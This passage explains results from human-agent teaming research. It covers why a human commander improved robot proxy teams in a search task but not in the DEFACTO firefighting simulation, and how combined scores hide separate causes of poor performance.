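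The search and fire results differ partly because the person had a different job in each. In DEFACTO, the commander took over a decision the proxies could make themselves, so she helped only if her choice was enough of an improvement to justify the delay. A search operator can do things the robots cannot, such as recognize a victim in a blurred camera picture. A person can therefore improve a team of robots in one task and harm a team of similar size in another, even if the proxies coordinate both teams equally well.

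Scores such as buildings saved also combine several effects. A commander may score badly because she chooses the wrong fires, chooses well but too slowly, or neglects half her engines. The DEFACTO model has a separate quantity for each of these, but the experiment measured only their combined result. Better information might correct poor choices, a time limit might correct slow ones, and leaving neglected engines with their proxies might correct the neglect. To choose among these remedies, researchers would have to record when each task reached the commander, when she answered, and what the proxies would have done instead.
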